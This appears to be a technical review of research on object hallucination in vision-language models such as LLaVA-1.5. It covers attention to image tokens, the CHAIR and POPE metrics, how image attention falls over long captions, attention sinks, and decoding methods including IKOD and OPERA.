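# Attention to image tokens as a signal of object hallucination in vision-language models

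## What is object hallucination, and how does a model attend to an image?

Vision-language models are neural networks that take an image and text as input and produce text. Object hallucination occurs when such a model names an object that is not in the image. *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) gives an early example. The captioning program Neural Baby Talk described a photograph as "A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench", but there was no bench. Another program's caption mentioned only the woman and the phone. Yet the caption with the bench scored higher, at 0.87 against 0.54, on CIDEr, a standard measure of similarity to human-written captions.

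The wording of such a caption doesn't reveal the error. A visually impaired reader who relies on the caption cannot check it, and Li, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, point to driving systems, where a misread scene could cause an accident. Researchers can count hallucinations on benchmark images because people have already listed the objects in them. Ordinary images have no such list, and using a second model or a human checker adds cost. A warning sign based on something the model already computes as it generates each word would require neither an object list nor a separate checker.

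Many hallucinated objects seem to come from a model's learned expectations rather than from the image, which makes attention weights an obvious candidate signal. Rohrbach and colleagues describe a caption that put a fork beside a plate of broccoli. A model that predicted objects from the image alone did not list a fork among its top guesses, while a model that predicted the next word from the preceding words ranked "fork" first. Expectations that come from text alone are called a language prior. Li and colleagues found a related pattern in four vision-language models: on average, between 42% and 55% of the hallucinated objects in an image belonged to the ten most common objects in MS COCO, a collection of more than 300,000 photographs that developers had used to build much of the models' training data. Most work on attention and hallucination starts from the hypothesis that a model attends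 less to the image while producing a word that depends more on these expectations than on the image.

### From image to caption

Most of this work uses models with three parts: a vision encoder, a small connecting network called a projector, and a language model. The most studied is LLaVA-1.5, from *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023). It crops the image to a square, resizes it to 336 by 336 pixels and divides it into 576 patches in a 24 by 24 grid. The encoder, CLIP, turns each patch into a vector. CLIP was trained on pairs of images and texts to give each image a vector similar to that of its matching text. The projector, a two-layer network, then converts each patch vector to the size the language model takes as input.

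The 576 resulting vectors are the image tokens. They come before the user's instruction in the input sequence and occupy positions just as word vectors do. Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024) explain in *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* that the image tokens are not word-like at this point. For example, the projector's output for a patch of car does not resemble the language model's vector for "car".

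Patches can exchange information with one another in the image encoder, so an image token may not represent only its own patch. Neo and colleagues tested this by overwriting image tokens with an average token, on images where LLaVA-1.5 had named a small object correctly. Overwriting the tokens directly over the object, about 13 of them, removed it from 33% of the descriptions. Overwriting the immediately neighbouring tokens as well, for about 33 in total, removed it from 72%. Information about an object therefore stays near its place in the image but extends into neighbouring tokens, which matters when reading a map of attention over patches.

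*MiniGPT-4* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2023), another commonly tested model, compresses the image much further. It reuses a module called the Q-Former from an earlier model, *BLIP-2* (2023). The Q-Former has 32 learned query vectors, each of which gathers information from the whole image. The language model therefore receives 32 image tokens instead of 576, and none of them corresponds to a particular patch.

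The language model is a transformer decoder, a stack of layers that each update the vector at every position in the sequence. In each layer, several attention heads work in parallel to bring in information from other positions, and a feed-forward network then processes each position separately. The 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 has 32 layers with 32 heads each, 1,024 in total. A causal mask prevents every position from attending to later ones. The image tokens come before the question, so their vectors cannot depend on it.

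The output layer converts the final vector at the last position into a probability for every text token (a word or piece of a word) in the vocabulary. The software picks a token, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again, repeating this until the model produces an end marker. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so the same image and instruction give the same caption each time. Beam search keeps several partial captions, extends all of them and returns the one with the best overall score. The experiments in *OPERA* (Huang, Dong and colleagues, 2023) keep five. Beam search can select a token that isn't the most probable at its step if it leads to a more probable caption.

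### What an attention weight measures

A head computes three vectors from each position: a query, a key and a value. To update a position, it compares that position's query with the keys of all the positions it may attend to, and the better the match, the more of the corresponding value it brings in. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), who introduced the transformer in *Attention Is All You Need*, wrote the operation as

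Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d_k) V

Here the rows of Q, K and V are the queries, keys and values, and d_k is the length of a key. QKᵀ holds a score for each pair of positions, and dividing by √d_k keeps the scores from growing with d_k. The softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total for that query. The resulting attention weights are positive and sum to one for each query in each head.

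A head therefore cannot raise its total weight on the text without lowering its total weight on the image, even if nothing about the image has changed. Image attention is the sum of the weights on image tokens. Suppose a toy head can attend to three image tokens and three text tokens, with the values below after the exponential step.

| Token | Value, case A | Weight, case A | Value, case B | Weight, case B |
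|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image token 1 | 4 | 0.20 | 4 | 0.13 |
| Image token 2 | 2 | 0.10 | 2 | 0.07 |
| Image token 3 | 2 | 0.10 | 2 | 0.07 |
| "woman" | 4 | 0.20 | 4 | 0.13 |
| "phone" | 2 | 0.10 | 2 | 0.07 |
| Full stop | 6 | 0.30 | 16 | 0.53 |
| Total | 20 | 1.00 | 30 | 1.00 |

In case A, image attention is 0.20 + 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.40. In case B, only the full stop has changed, and image attention drops to 8/30, or about 0.27. A low value can therefore mean either a weak match with the image or a strong match with something in the text, and it is impossible to tell which from the number alone.

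Image attention also depends on the number of tokens. A head that spread its weight evenly over 576 image tokens and 60 text tokens would have an image attention of about 0.91. With MiniGPT-4's 32 image tokens and the same 60 text tokens, it would be about 0.35. Raw values are therefore hard to compare across models, and even within one model, the share of image tokens falls as the caption adds text tokens.

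*Devils in Middle Layers of Large Vision-Language Models* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) calls image attention the visual attention ratio and computes it for each head in each layer. This gives 1,024 values for every token LLaVA-1.5 generates, which researchers average or sum in different ways. The paper's detection score, SVAR, averages the ratio over heads and sums it over a range of middle layers. *HaloProbe* (Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues, 2026) averages attention over only the 20 most attended image tokens, so values from the two papers are not directly comparable.

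The phrase "the attention of an object token" can also be misleading. The model predicts "bench" from the position just before it, when the word is not yet in the sequence, and Jiang and colleagues assign the attention weights from that prediction step to "bench".

An attention weight measures how much of a value vector enters the head's sum, not what the vector contains. To examine the contents, researchers often use the logit lens, which applies the model's output layer to a vector from an intermediate layer and reads off the most probable word. *Encoded but Unused* (2026) shows that for image tokens inside the outline of a plate, the lens produces nothing informative in the early layers, then "plate", "white" and "round" from the middle layers onward. The lens can reveal only what the output layer can express as a word, so an unreadable vector may still carry information that later layers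 use.

### Counting hallucinated objects

To test any signal of hallucination, researchers need to know which objects in a caption are actually in the image. The usual procedure is CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance), which Rohrbach and colleagues built on the 80 object categories of MS COCO. It splits a caption into words, makes each word singular and looks it up in a list of synonyms, so that "player" counts as a person. A special rule keeps "hot dog" from counting as a dog. CHAIR counts an object as real if it appears in the image's COCO annotations, and as hallucinated otherwise.

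Those annotations combine outlines that annotators drew around objects with captions that people wrote for the same image. The outlines have a category for dining tables but not for coffee tables, so they can miss a table that a caption correctly mentions. The human-written captions leave out many visible objects. Rohrbach and colleagues found that using either source alone inflated the hallucination rate. Words outside the 80 categories are not counted, so a caption can mention a lamp that isn't in the image without raising the rate.

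Detectors that use attention need labels for tokens rather than words. When an object word has several tokens, Jiang and colleagues and Zohrabi and colleagues both keep only the first, called the object token.

CHAIR yields two rates:

CHAIR_S = captions with at least one hallucinated object / all captions

CHAIR_I = hallucinated object mentions / all object mentions

Take the two captions of the woman with the phone. The first names a person, a phone and a bench, and the second a person and a phone. One caption of two contains a hallucinated object, so CHAIR_S is 50%. One mention of five is hallucinated, so CHAIR_I is 20%. (Readers who consult the OPERA paper will find the two formulas printed the wrong way round, although its results fit the standard definitions.)

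CHAIR_S depends heavily on caption length, since a longer caption has more chances to include a hallucinated object. A method can therefore appear to reduce hallucination merely by shortening captions. Huang and colleagues measured 45.0% for LLaVA-1.5 with greedy decoding when they allowed up to 512 tokens, and 20.6% when they stopped the captions at 64. The wording of the prompt also matters. When Li and colleagues asked the original LLaVA for "a brief description" instead of "a short caption" of the same kind of image, CHAIR_S rose from 32.7% to 62.7% and the average caption grew by about 40%.

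Li and colleagues designed POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation) to avoid the problem. It consists of yes/no questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?", half of them about objects that are present. The absent objects are chosen at random, from the most common objects in the dataset, or from those that most often appear alongside the objects in the image. The last two settings use the language prior. POPE provides little information about hallucination in long captions because its answers are only a word or a short sentence.

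Precision is the share of "yes" answers that are correct, and recall is the share of questions about present objects that the model answers with "yes". On the random questions, the original LLaVA had a recall of 99.8% and a precision of 52.3%, because it answered "yes" 95% of the time. The F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is high only when both of them are high. In tests by Liu and colleagues, the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5 did far better, with F1 scores between 84 and 87.

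Accuracy is a poor measure for detectors that sort object tokens into real and hallucinated, because real objects far outnumber hallucinated ones. Zohrabi and colleagues calculated that, in a sample of captions for 5,000 COCO images, a detector that labelled every object real would be right more than 84% of the time. AUROC avoids this problem by measuring the probability that a detector ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, so 50% is chance and 100% is perfect separation. Jiang and colleagues and Zohrabi and colleagues both treat real objects as the positive cases, so precision and recall in their results measure how well a detector identifies real objects, not hallucinated ones.

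Newer models hallucinate less, but the problem has not gone away. Zohrabi and colleagues asked several models to describe 500 COCO images in detail, with greedy decoding and a limit of 512 tokens:

| Model | CHAIR_S (%) | CHAIR_I (%) | F1 for objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 51.6 | 15.2 | 75.1 |
| InternVL3.5 | 31.6 | 8.7 | 74.5 |
| Qwen3-VL | 24.8 | 8.0 | 74.6 |

The F1 score here combines the share of named objects that are in the image with the share of objects in the image that the caption names. It barely differs between the three models, even though the newer ones make far fewer false mentions. This suggests that the newer models also leave out more of what is in the image, and that they make fewer false mentions partly because they say less.

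All three are open models, and Zohrabi and colleagues used versions with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Huang and colleagues used only 7-billion-parameter models, and Jiang and colleagues used mainly those. Researchers use open models because anyone can download them and record their attention weights, whereas companies that run closed models generally give outsiders only the output text. Most of the evidence on attention and hallucination therefore comes from models much smaller than the leading commercial ones, and a good deal of it comes from LLaVA-1.5 alone.

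## Does attention to the image fall as a caption grows longer?

Several groups have measured image attention while a model writes a caption, and they have all found that it falls. Min, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Summary-Guided Decoding*, generated 5,000 descriptions of COCO images with LLaVA-1.5. The model attended strongly to the image tokens at first and much less as the description grew. Jung, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Attention Never Fades*, found the same in 3,000 LLaVA-1.5 captions of images from DOCCI, a collection of photographs with long human-written descriptions. (The title refers to SPARC, their method for strengthening image attention, and not to what they measured.)

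Jung and colleagues also looked at where the remaining attention goes. In their example, the model captions an image of a person skiing. Its attention starts on the relevant parts of the image but later gathers on unrelated patches, often the same ones whatever the model is writing. They show this drift in example images but give no statistic, so it is unclear how common it is.

In *IKOD* (2025), Yang, Cui and colleagues report the broadest measurements, from eight models describing 500 COCO images. They divided each caption into 20 equal parts and compared the average image attention in the first and last parts. It fell by 53% (InternVL3) to 80% (LLaVA-OneVision) in seven of the models, and by 26% in the eighth, InstructBLIP, which uses a Q-Former and has only 32 image tokens. Image attention was lower in the last fifth of the caption than in the first for 91.1% to 99.5% of heads, depending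 on the model.

In all eight models, hallucinated objects came later than real ones, by 4.8 to 21.8 percentage points of the caption's length. They also had lower image attention, but only by 0.1% to 9.7%. In a second analysis, Yang and colleagues found that image attention averaged 20.0% for real objects and 17.8% for hallucinated ones. For tokens of all kinds, it averaged 17.9% early in the caption and 13.8% late. On average, hallucinated objects therefore get about as much image attention as early tokens, and more than late ones. The difference between early and late tokens is nearly twice the difference between real and hallucinated objects, which makes position an obvious confounder.

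### How much of the fall is arithmetic?

At least part of the fall follows from the softmax, since every generated token receives a share of the attention. Yang and colleagues attribute the fall to this effect, which they call dilution.

Suppose that in some head the 576 image tokens of LLaVA-1.5 contribute one unit each to the softmax total, and the prompt contributes 1,424 units. The image share is 576/2,000, or 28.8%. If the model then generates 100 tokens that contribute 10 units each, the image share drops to 576/3,000, or 19.2%, although no image score has changed. In general, after n generated tokens,

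image share = A / (A + P + nw)

where A is the contribution of the image tokens, P that of the prompt and w the average contribution of a generated token. The result depends heavily on w:

| Units per generated token | Image share after 100 tokens | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.4% | 5% |
| 10 | 19.2% | 33% |
| 23 | 13.4% | 53% |

Jung and colleagues argue that added text cannot fully explain the fall, because there are far more image tokens than text tokens. Their argument holds in the first row of the table, where a text token and an image token contribute the same amount, but fails in the other two rows. The relative fall is nw / (A + P + nw), so it depends on how much the new tokens add to the existing total rather than on the number of image tokens.

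The measured shares suggest that text tokens contribute more. Most of the models that Yang and colleagues tested have several hundred image tokens, yet these received less than a fifth of the attention on average, even early in the caption. Some of the rest probably goes to a few prompt tokens that receive heavy attention throughout, so the shares don't show how much a generated token contributes. But the 23 units in the last row are not implausible, because the softmax is exponential and a token needs a score only about 3.1 higher than that of a one-unit token to reach them.

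InstructBLIP shows the shallowest fall, although it has only 32 image tokens. If a large number of image tokens protected the image from dilution, its fall should be the steepest. InstructBLIP differs from the other models in more than its token count, so this is weak evidence about the cause, but it still counts against using the number of image tokens to rule out dilution.

Dilution could therefore produce a fall as large as the one researchers have measured, but it may not explain all of it. The calculation holds the query fixed, whereas a real model computes a new query at every step, which may match the image tokens better or worse than the last. Separating this effect from dilution would require the attention scores of the image tokens before the softmax.

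### Hallucination also rises with length

Jiang and colleagues generated LLaVA-1.5 captions with different upper limits on length, while Min and colleagues set an exact length. Both used greedy decoding. The last column gives recall, which here means the share of the objects in the image that the caption names.

| Tokens | CHAIR_S, upper limit (Jiang and colleagues) | CHAIR_I, upper limit | CHAIR_S, fixed length (Min and colleagues) | CHAIR_I, fixed length | Recall, fixed length |
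|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 23.8% | 8.0% | 27.0% | 7.5% | 65.3% |
| 128 | 52.4% | 15.5% | 53.0% | 13.1% | 78.9% |
| 256 | 53.0% | 15.6% | 67.5% | 16.7% | 83.1% |
| 512 | 53.0% | 15.6% | 69.5% | 17.4% | 84.1% |

Greedy decoding produces the same opening whatever the length limit, so the first two rows for Jiang and colleagues describe the same captions cut at two points. About 24% of the captions contain a hallucinated object within the first 64 tokens, and another 29% have their first one in the next 64. The rate then levels off because LLaVA-1.5 usually stops by itself. Its captions averaged 84 words in the tests by Yang and colleagues. When the length was fixed at 256 tokens, hallucination kept rising.

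Mentioning more objects would by itself raise CHAIR_S but not CHAIR_I, which nearly doubled from 8.0% at 64 tokens to 15.5% at 128. If the captions named as many objects in the second 64 tokens as in the first, about 23% of the later mentions would have to be hallucinated to produce that increase.

So image attention falls over the course of a caption while the risk of hallucination rises. But at least two other things that change as the caption grows could raise the risk by themselves.

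One possible explanation is the order in which a model names objects. If it starts with the most prominent ones, only small, partly hidden or doubtful objects are left for later, and errors would increase even if image attention stayed constant. The recall figures fit this explanation, rising by almost 14 percentage points from 64 to 128 tokens but by only one point from 256 to 512.

Zheng, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses*, tested a version of this idea by changing how much was left to describe. They used LLaVA-1.5, MiniGPT-4 and Qwen-VL-Chat on 500 COCO images. In one experiment, they cropped each image to a central square with about a third of the original area and relabelled the objects. In another, they used the full image, put two sentences describing it in the prompt and asked the model for other details. Hallucinations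 came earlier in the response in both experiments, and adding more descriptive sentences to the prompt moved them earlier still.

The second experiment can't separate the two explanations, because the extra sentences also dilute image attention. The crop is better evidence because LLaVA-1.5 still receives 576 image tokens and the same prompt, so dilution should proceed much as before, but the model runs out of real objects to describe sooner. Zheng and colleagues also gave the models five different prompts for each image. Only about 30% of the hallucinated objects they counted appeared in just one of the five responses, so most hallucinations seem to depend partly on the particular image, not just on the amount of text before them.

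The other possibility is that the model relies more on its own earlier text. To measure this, Min and colleagues ran LLaVA-1.5 twice at each step on the same text, once with the image and once without it, and computed the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two sets of next-token probabilities. The divergence is zero when the image makes no difference. It was large for nouns and adjectives and small for words such as "is" and "will", and it shrank as the text grew, even for nouns.

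Min and colleagues interpret this as growing over-reliance on the language prior, but it may also be that the earlier text makes later words easier to predict. Once a caption has mentioned a kitchen, a sink and a woman cooking, "stove" is a good guess even without the image, and it may well be right. A small divergence shows only that the image adds little to the prediction at that point.

### Two ways to shorten the text

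If a long text context causes the problem, shortening it should reduce hallucination. Summary-Guided Decoding and IKOD both shorten the context during generation, without retraining the model.

Min and colleagues' Summary-Guided Decoding summarizes the text so far after each sentence, using either the vision-language model itself or a small separate language model. The vision-language model then predicts the next words from the image and the summary instead of the earlier sentences. Predicting every word this way makes the writing worse, so the method uses the summary only for nouns, proper nouns, adjectives and numbers. For all other words, the model uses the full text as usual. To identify the type of the next word, the software generates one word ahead and runs a part-of-speech tagger.

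On 200 COCO images, the version in which LLaVA-1.5 writes its own summaries lowered CHAIR_S from 51.5% to 43.0% and CHAIR_I from 13.7% to 11.1%, while recall stayed at 79.1%. Using the summary for every word lowered CHAIR_S further, to 39.0%, but recall fell to 75.8% and GPT-4o's rating of the writing dropped from 4.9 to 4.06 out of 5, compared with 4.84 for the selective version. The selective version needs about three times as much computation as greedy decoding, or 2.3 times with the small summariser.

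When the fixed caption length increased from 64 to 256 tokens, CHAIR_S rose by 40.5 percentage points with greedy decoding and by 31.5 with Summary-Guided Decoding, so the method removed less than a quarter of the increase. This comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of text length, because the summaries also grow and the model still uses the full text for many words. But it suggests that the length of the preceding text explains only part of the increase, as one would expect if captions mention the easy objects first.

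IKOD, the method of Yang and colleagues, shortens the text inside the model instead. To avoid recomputing the keys and values of earlier positions at every step, the software stores them in what is known as the key-value cache. IKOD makes a second, smaller version of this cache:

1. In each layer, it gives every text position after the image a score, which is the image attention that position had when the model processed it.
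2. It selects the 40% of these positions with the lowest scores as anchors. More than half of the anchors are function words or punctuation marks.
3. It assigns each text position to the nearest anchor and averages the keys and values within each group. The image tokens stay as they are.
4. It runs the current token on the smaller cache, which gives a second set of logits, the scores that the output layer assigns to possible next tokens.
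5. It multiplies the second set by a fixed weight, adds it to the original logits and picks a token. Only tokens that the original model considers at least a tenth as probable as its top choice are eligible.

An adaptive version, IKOD-A, adjusts the weight in step 5 during generation and raises it as image attention falls.

Merging always increases the image share for a given query. The score of an averaged key is the average of the original scores. Because the exponential function is convex, the exponential of this average is at most the average of the original exponentials. A group of several tokens therefore contributes at most as much as its average member did, rather than the sum of all its members. In the example above, merging 100 generated tokens of 10 units each into 40 groups would reduce their total from 1,000 units to 400 and raise the image share from 19.2% to 24.0%.

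In real captions, IKOD's merging raised average image attention late in the caption from 13.8% to 21.5%, more than the unmerged models had early on. This is the most direct evidence that accumulated text can account for a fall as large as the measured one. It does not show that accumulated text alone caused the fall, because IKOD also merges the part of the prompt that follows the image.

Averaged over the eight models, IKOD reduced CHAIR_I from 10.1% to 8.0% and CHAIR_S from 36.9% to 32.4%, while the captions became longer. LLaVA-1.5's CHAIR_S fell from 51.4% to 40.2%, but the newer Qwen3-VL's fell only from 53.6% to 52.0%. Generation took 14% longer. LLaVA-OneVision's recall also fell from 65.7% to 59.7%, and average accuracy on MMBench, a general test of image understanding, dropped from 68.9% to 64.8%. IKOD-A reduced recall and MMBench accuracy less but removed fewer hallucinations.

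One of the paper's control experiments raises doubts about whether IKOD works mainly by restoring attention to the image. When Yang and colleagues chose the positions with the highest scores as anchors, image attention at hallucinated objects rose by 2.4 percentage points, compared with 6.2 for the standard method. Yet average CHAIR_I was 8.4%, almost as good as the standard method's 8.0%. If restoring image attention were the main reason for the improvement, the standard method should have had a larger advantage. Averaging the keys and values also blurs the earlier words, which may by itself weaken the language prior.

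### Long reasoning chains

Reasoning models can write hundreds of tokens of working before they answer, which leaves more tokens over which attention to the image can fall. *More Thinking, Less Seeing?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared eight such models with the Qwen2.5-VL models they were built from. The reasoning models did worse on five tests of perception and hallucination. They also gave less attention to the image and more to the instruction, and this shift grew as their reasoning got longer. Accuracy, however, usually rose and then fell with the length of the reasoning, and it peaked at a greater length on mathematics than on perception tests.

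Other measurements show a similar decline. In *More Thought, Less Accuracy?* (2025), image attention falls to a negligible level by the end of the reasoning chain. *SPD-Faith Bench* (2026) reports a steeper decline on mathematics problems than on spotting differences between images. *Rethinking Visual Token Retention in Multimodal Reasoning* (Sammani and Deligiannis, 2026) tracked image attention in eight recent models from the Qwen3-VL, InternVL-3.5 and Molmo2 families, with 2 to 38 billion parameters. It peaked within the first few tens of tokens and then declined steadily, while attention to the generated text grew until it dominated. *On Test-Time Scaling for Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes the same early peak.

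These studies also show that dilution is not the whole explanation. If attention scores stayed the same, the image's share could only fall, and all earlier tokens would lose attention in the same proportion. A rise to an early peak is inconsistent with the first prediction. *Attention-guided Fine-tuning of Multimodal Large Language Models Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) also reports that, in smaller models, image attention rises sharply again when the model writes its answer after the full reasoning chain. The shift from image to instruction that Liu, Xu and colleagues observed is inconsistent with the second prediction, because both were in the input from the start. The scores must therefore change with what the model is writing.

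Low image attention late in a chain of thought need not be harmful, since the model may already have extracted what it needs. Sun, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Mitigating Visual Forgetting via Take-along Visual Conditioning for Multi-modal Long CoT Reasoning*. They deleted the image while QVQ-72B-Preview, a reasoning model, was partway through mathematics problems that it could not solve from the text alone. Deleting the image early could lower accuracy by about 20 percentage points, but deleting it halfway through lowered accuracy only from 43.1% to 40.9%.

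Sammani and Deligiannis also removed all the image tokens at fixed points in the output. On WeMath, a set of visual mathematics problems, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL scored 72.3% with the image available throughout, 64.6% with removal at step 50, and 71.7% with removal at step 200. Some answers had already ended by step 200, so the last score understates the effect of removing the image. On HallusionBench, which tests models with visual illusions and misleading questions, removal at step 50 did not change the same model's accuracy. But on the logic puzzles of LogicVista, the 32-billion-parameter model lost more than five points with removal at step 200 and four with removal at step 300.

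In *More Thought, Less Accuracy?*, showing the model the image again at regular intervals improved accuracy by about 1.5% over ordinary reasoning, so late access to the image helps reasoning somewhat. Captioning probably depends on late access more than most reasoning does. A model can read the numbers off a diagram once and then calculate with them, but to keep naming new objects in a caption, it needs new information from the image for each one, unless the earlier tokens already carry it.

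## What are columnar attention patterns, and how are they used to suppress hallucination?

As a model writes a caption, a few of the caption's tokens draw much more attention than the rest. An attention map is a grid with a row for each position that attends and a column for each position it can attend to. When many later tokens attend strongly to the same earlier token, its column forms a vertical stripe, or columnar pattern. Huang and colleagues found these stripes in captions from the vision-language models InstructBLIP, MiniGPT-4, LLaVA-1.5 and Shikra. The stripes often appeared in the columns of tokens with little meaning of their own, such as full stops and quotation marks.

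Hallucinations often came soon afterwards. In one example, InstructBLIP described a young man jumping over a tree trunk on a skateboard, ended the sentence, and continued, "Additionally, there are two cars parked in the area". The hallucinated word "cars" was the sixth token after the full stop.

Huang and colleagues support the connection with two measurements. For each model, they counted the hallucinations in captions of 100 images and found that most began within ten tokens after a stripe. The first version of their paper gives the share as 80% to 95%, but the final version omits this figure. They also split the captions of 5,000 COCO images at the tokens with stripes and computed CHAIR for each piece. The scores rose as more of these tokens accumulated.

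They propose that a token under a stripe acts as a summary token, which gathers information from the text before it. Later tokens then draw on the summary instead of on everything that came earlier. A single vector can't hold all the detail of an image and a long text, so some visual information is lost with each summary. The image tokens are also near the start of the sequence, far from the word the model is about to write. If the model relies on a nearby summary instead of the image, the language prior has more influence. After mentioning a road, for example, the model might mention cars even if the image shows none.

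### Anchors and sinks in text models

Research on text models offers two explanations for why so much attention might gather on one token. The first comes from *Label Words are Anchors* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023), which Huang and colleagues cite as consistent with their own observation. Wang, Li and colleagues gave two text models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J, a few labelled examples, such as a review followed by "positive", and then a new text to label. In the early layers, information from the examples collected at the label words that followed them, which the paper calls anchors, and in the later layers the model used these words to choose its answer.

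To test the first step, Wang and colleagues stopped the label words from attending to any earlier text in the first five layers, which substantially changed the models' answers. Doing the same to randomly chosen non-label words, or to the label words in the last five layers, had little effect. To test the second step, they measured how well the attention on each label word predicted the model's answer. In the later layers, it did so with an AUROC of nearly 80%.

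These experiments show that a model can use a few tokens as summaries. But the anchors were label words, which are central to the task, whereas a full stop carries almost no information about an image. Relying on anchors also did not make the models unreliable. In the same paper, replacing the full examples with the stored vectors of their anchors made the models 1.8 times as fast, with only a small loss of performance.

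The second account is the attention sink, which Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) described in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*. Above the first two layers of Llama-2-7B, a text model, the heads attend heavily to the first token even when it has no bearing on the next word. The paper attributes this to the softmax, which forces the attention weights to sum to one, so a head with no good match must still put its attention somewhere. The first token is a convenient place because every later position can attend to it.

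Xiao and colleagues tested whether the content of the first tokens mattered. They ran the larger Llama-2-13B on a book of 65,000 tokens and measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts the text better:

| Tokens the model could attend to | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| The latest 1,024 | 5,158 |
| The first 4 and the latest 1,020 | 5.40 |
| 4 line breaks in place of the first 4, and the latest 1,020 | 5.60 |

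Removing the first few tokens made the model break down, but replacing them with meaningless line breaks let it work almost as well as before. The model therefore needed the sink for normal prediction, but the sink's content hardly mattered.

A stripe could thus mark a useful summary, a place for spare attention, or both, and the attention map alone can't show which. There is evidence for both in vision-language models. *Mirage in the Eyes* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that up to 73.5% of the sink tokens in LLaVA-1.5's responses were non-content words, such as punctuation marks and articles, which fits the idea of spare attention. But in the middle layers, the sink tokens' vectors resembled the combined image and text input more closely than other tokens' vectors did, which suggests that the sink tokens had gathered information from it. Image tokens can also act as sinks.

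If full stops do carry information about the image, a model that attends to them is using the image indirectly. Image attention does not measure this indirect use, so a low value would overstate how much visual information the model had lost. The summary hypothesis therefore suggests why image attention might fall and why the fall might do less harm than it seems to.

### Do the stripes explain the errors?

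The rise in CHAIR from one piece of a caption to the next is weak evidence that summary tokens cause hallucination, because summary tokens accumulate as the caption gets longer. Later in a caption, the model may also have already named the easy objects, and the language prior has more generated text to draw on. Splitting the captions every 20 tokens, regardless of attention, might have produced a similar curve. To separate the effect of summary tokens from that of position, researchers would have to compare objects at the same position in captions with different numbers of summary tokens.

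The finding that hallucinations start soon after a stripe lacks a base rate, and many words may fall that close to a stripe anyway. In one caption that Huang and colleagues print, LLaVA-1.5 describes a bowl of bananas, nuts and oatmeal on a table in five sentences totalling 98 words. From the second sentence on, 49% of the words are within ten words of the preceding full stop. If commas and the word "and" also count as possible stripes, 95% of the words after the first comma are within ten words of one. A figure of 80% to 95% for hallucinations could therefore be far above the base rate or no higher, depending on which tokens had stripes.

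Another problem is that captions often introduce a new object near the start of a sentence or clause, as in "there are two cars" or "a bottle can be seen", so real objects introduced this way would also come soon after punctuation. It would be useful to compare how far real and hallucinated objects are from the last stripe, but Huang and colleagues do not report these distances.

*Mirage in the Eyes* adds a measurement that at first seems to support the hypothesis. It measures how closely captions match their images using CLIPScore, the similarity between CLIP's vectors for an image and a sentence. In several models' captions, the average score was markedly lower after the sink token than before it.

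However, the same paper found a similar decline in the captions used to train such models, which OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4V wrote for the datasets LLaVA-Instruct-150k and ALLaVA-4V. The first few sentences usually described the image closely, and later ones added minor details, general impressions or associations. A model that learned to imitate this structure would write sentences less closely related to the image towards the end, even if it had no attention sinks. A full stop also separates the descriptive opening from what follows, so a stripe there could coincide with the change of subject without causing it.

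Stripes also occur without hallucination. Xiao and colleagues used the text of an ordinary book in their experiments, and the anchors in text models contributed to correct answers. In the supplement to their paper, Huang and colleagues show stripes at regular intervals in MiniGPT-4's attention map as it repeats one sentence about an open oven. The fault there is repetition, which can happen as easily with an accurate sentence as with a false one.

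None of this rules out the hypothesis, because a sink that is harmless in a text model could still cause errors in a captioner that needs the image for each new object. But the observations show only that stripes and hallucinations often occur near each other. A more direct test would block later tokens from attending to a full stop and leave everything else unchanged, as the anchor experiments did with label words. Huang and colleagues instead built a decoding method that avoids text with strong stripes.

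### How OPERA works

OPERA is a modified beam search. It does not alter the model or its attention weights. It uses the weights to decide which of several possible continuations to keep. For each candidate token, the procedure described by Huang and colleagues has five steps:

1. Take the last layer's attention weights for a window of recently generated tokens. The window leaves out the image and the prompt.
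2. For each pair of tokens in the window, keep the largest weight from any head, and renormalize the results.
3. Multiply every weight by 50.
4. In each column, multiply the scaled weights together, from the token's own row down to the latest row.
5. Take the largest of these products as the penalty and subtract it from the candidate's logit.

In symbols, the penalty is

φ = max over j of (σω_{j,j} × σω_{j+1,j} × … × σω_{t−1,j})

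where ω_{i,j} is the weight that row i gives to column j, t − 1 is the latest row and σ is the scaling factor of 50. The adjusted logit is the original logit minus αφ, and α is 1 by default.

The product is much larger for a persistent stripe than for an isolated high weight. The table shows how the product changes down three columns. The first has a weight of 0.04 in every row, the second has 0.01 in every row, and the third has 0.04 in four rows but 0.001 in the fifth.

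| Rows so far | Steady 0.04 | Steady 0.01 | 0.04, then a gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.25 | 4 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.13 | 8 |
| 4 | 16 | 0.06 | 16 |
| 5 | 32 | 0.03 | 0.8 |

After scaling, a weight of 0.04 becomes 2, and multiplying five such rows gives 2⁵ = 32. A weight of 0.01 becomes 0.5, and five rows give 0.5⁵, or about 0.03. A weight of 0.02 becomes 1, which leaves the product unchanged. A fourfold difference in attention thus becomes about a thousandfold difference in the penalty. A single token with almost no attention to the column can lower the penalty from 16 to 0.8.

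By default, OPERA considers five next tokens for each of its five partial captions, or beams, making 25 candidates. The penalty for a candidate depends on the attention weights that result from adding it, so OPERA has to run the model on every candidate. The released code includes a setting that uses less computation by considering only one candidate per beam.

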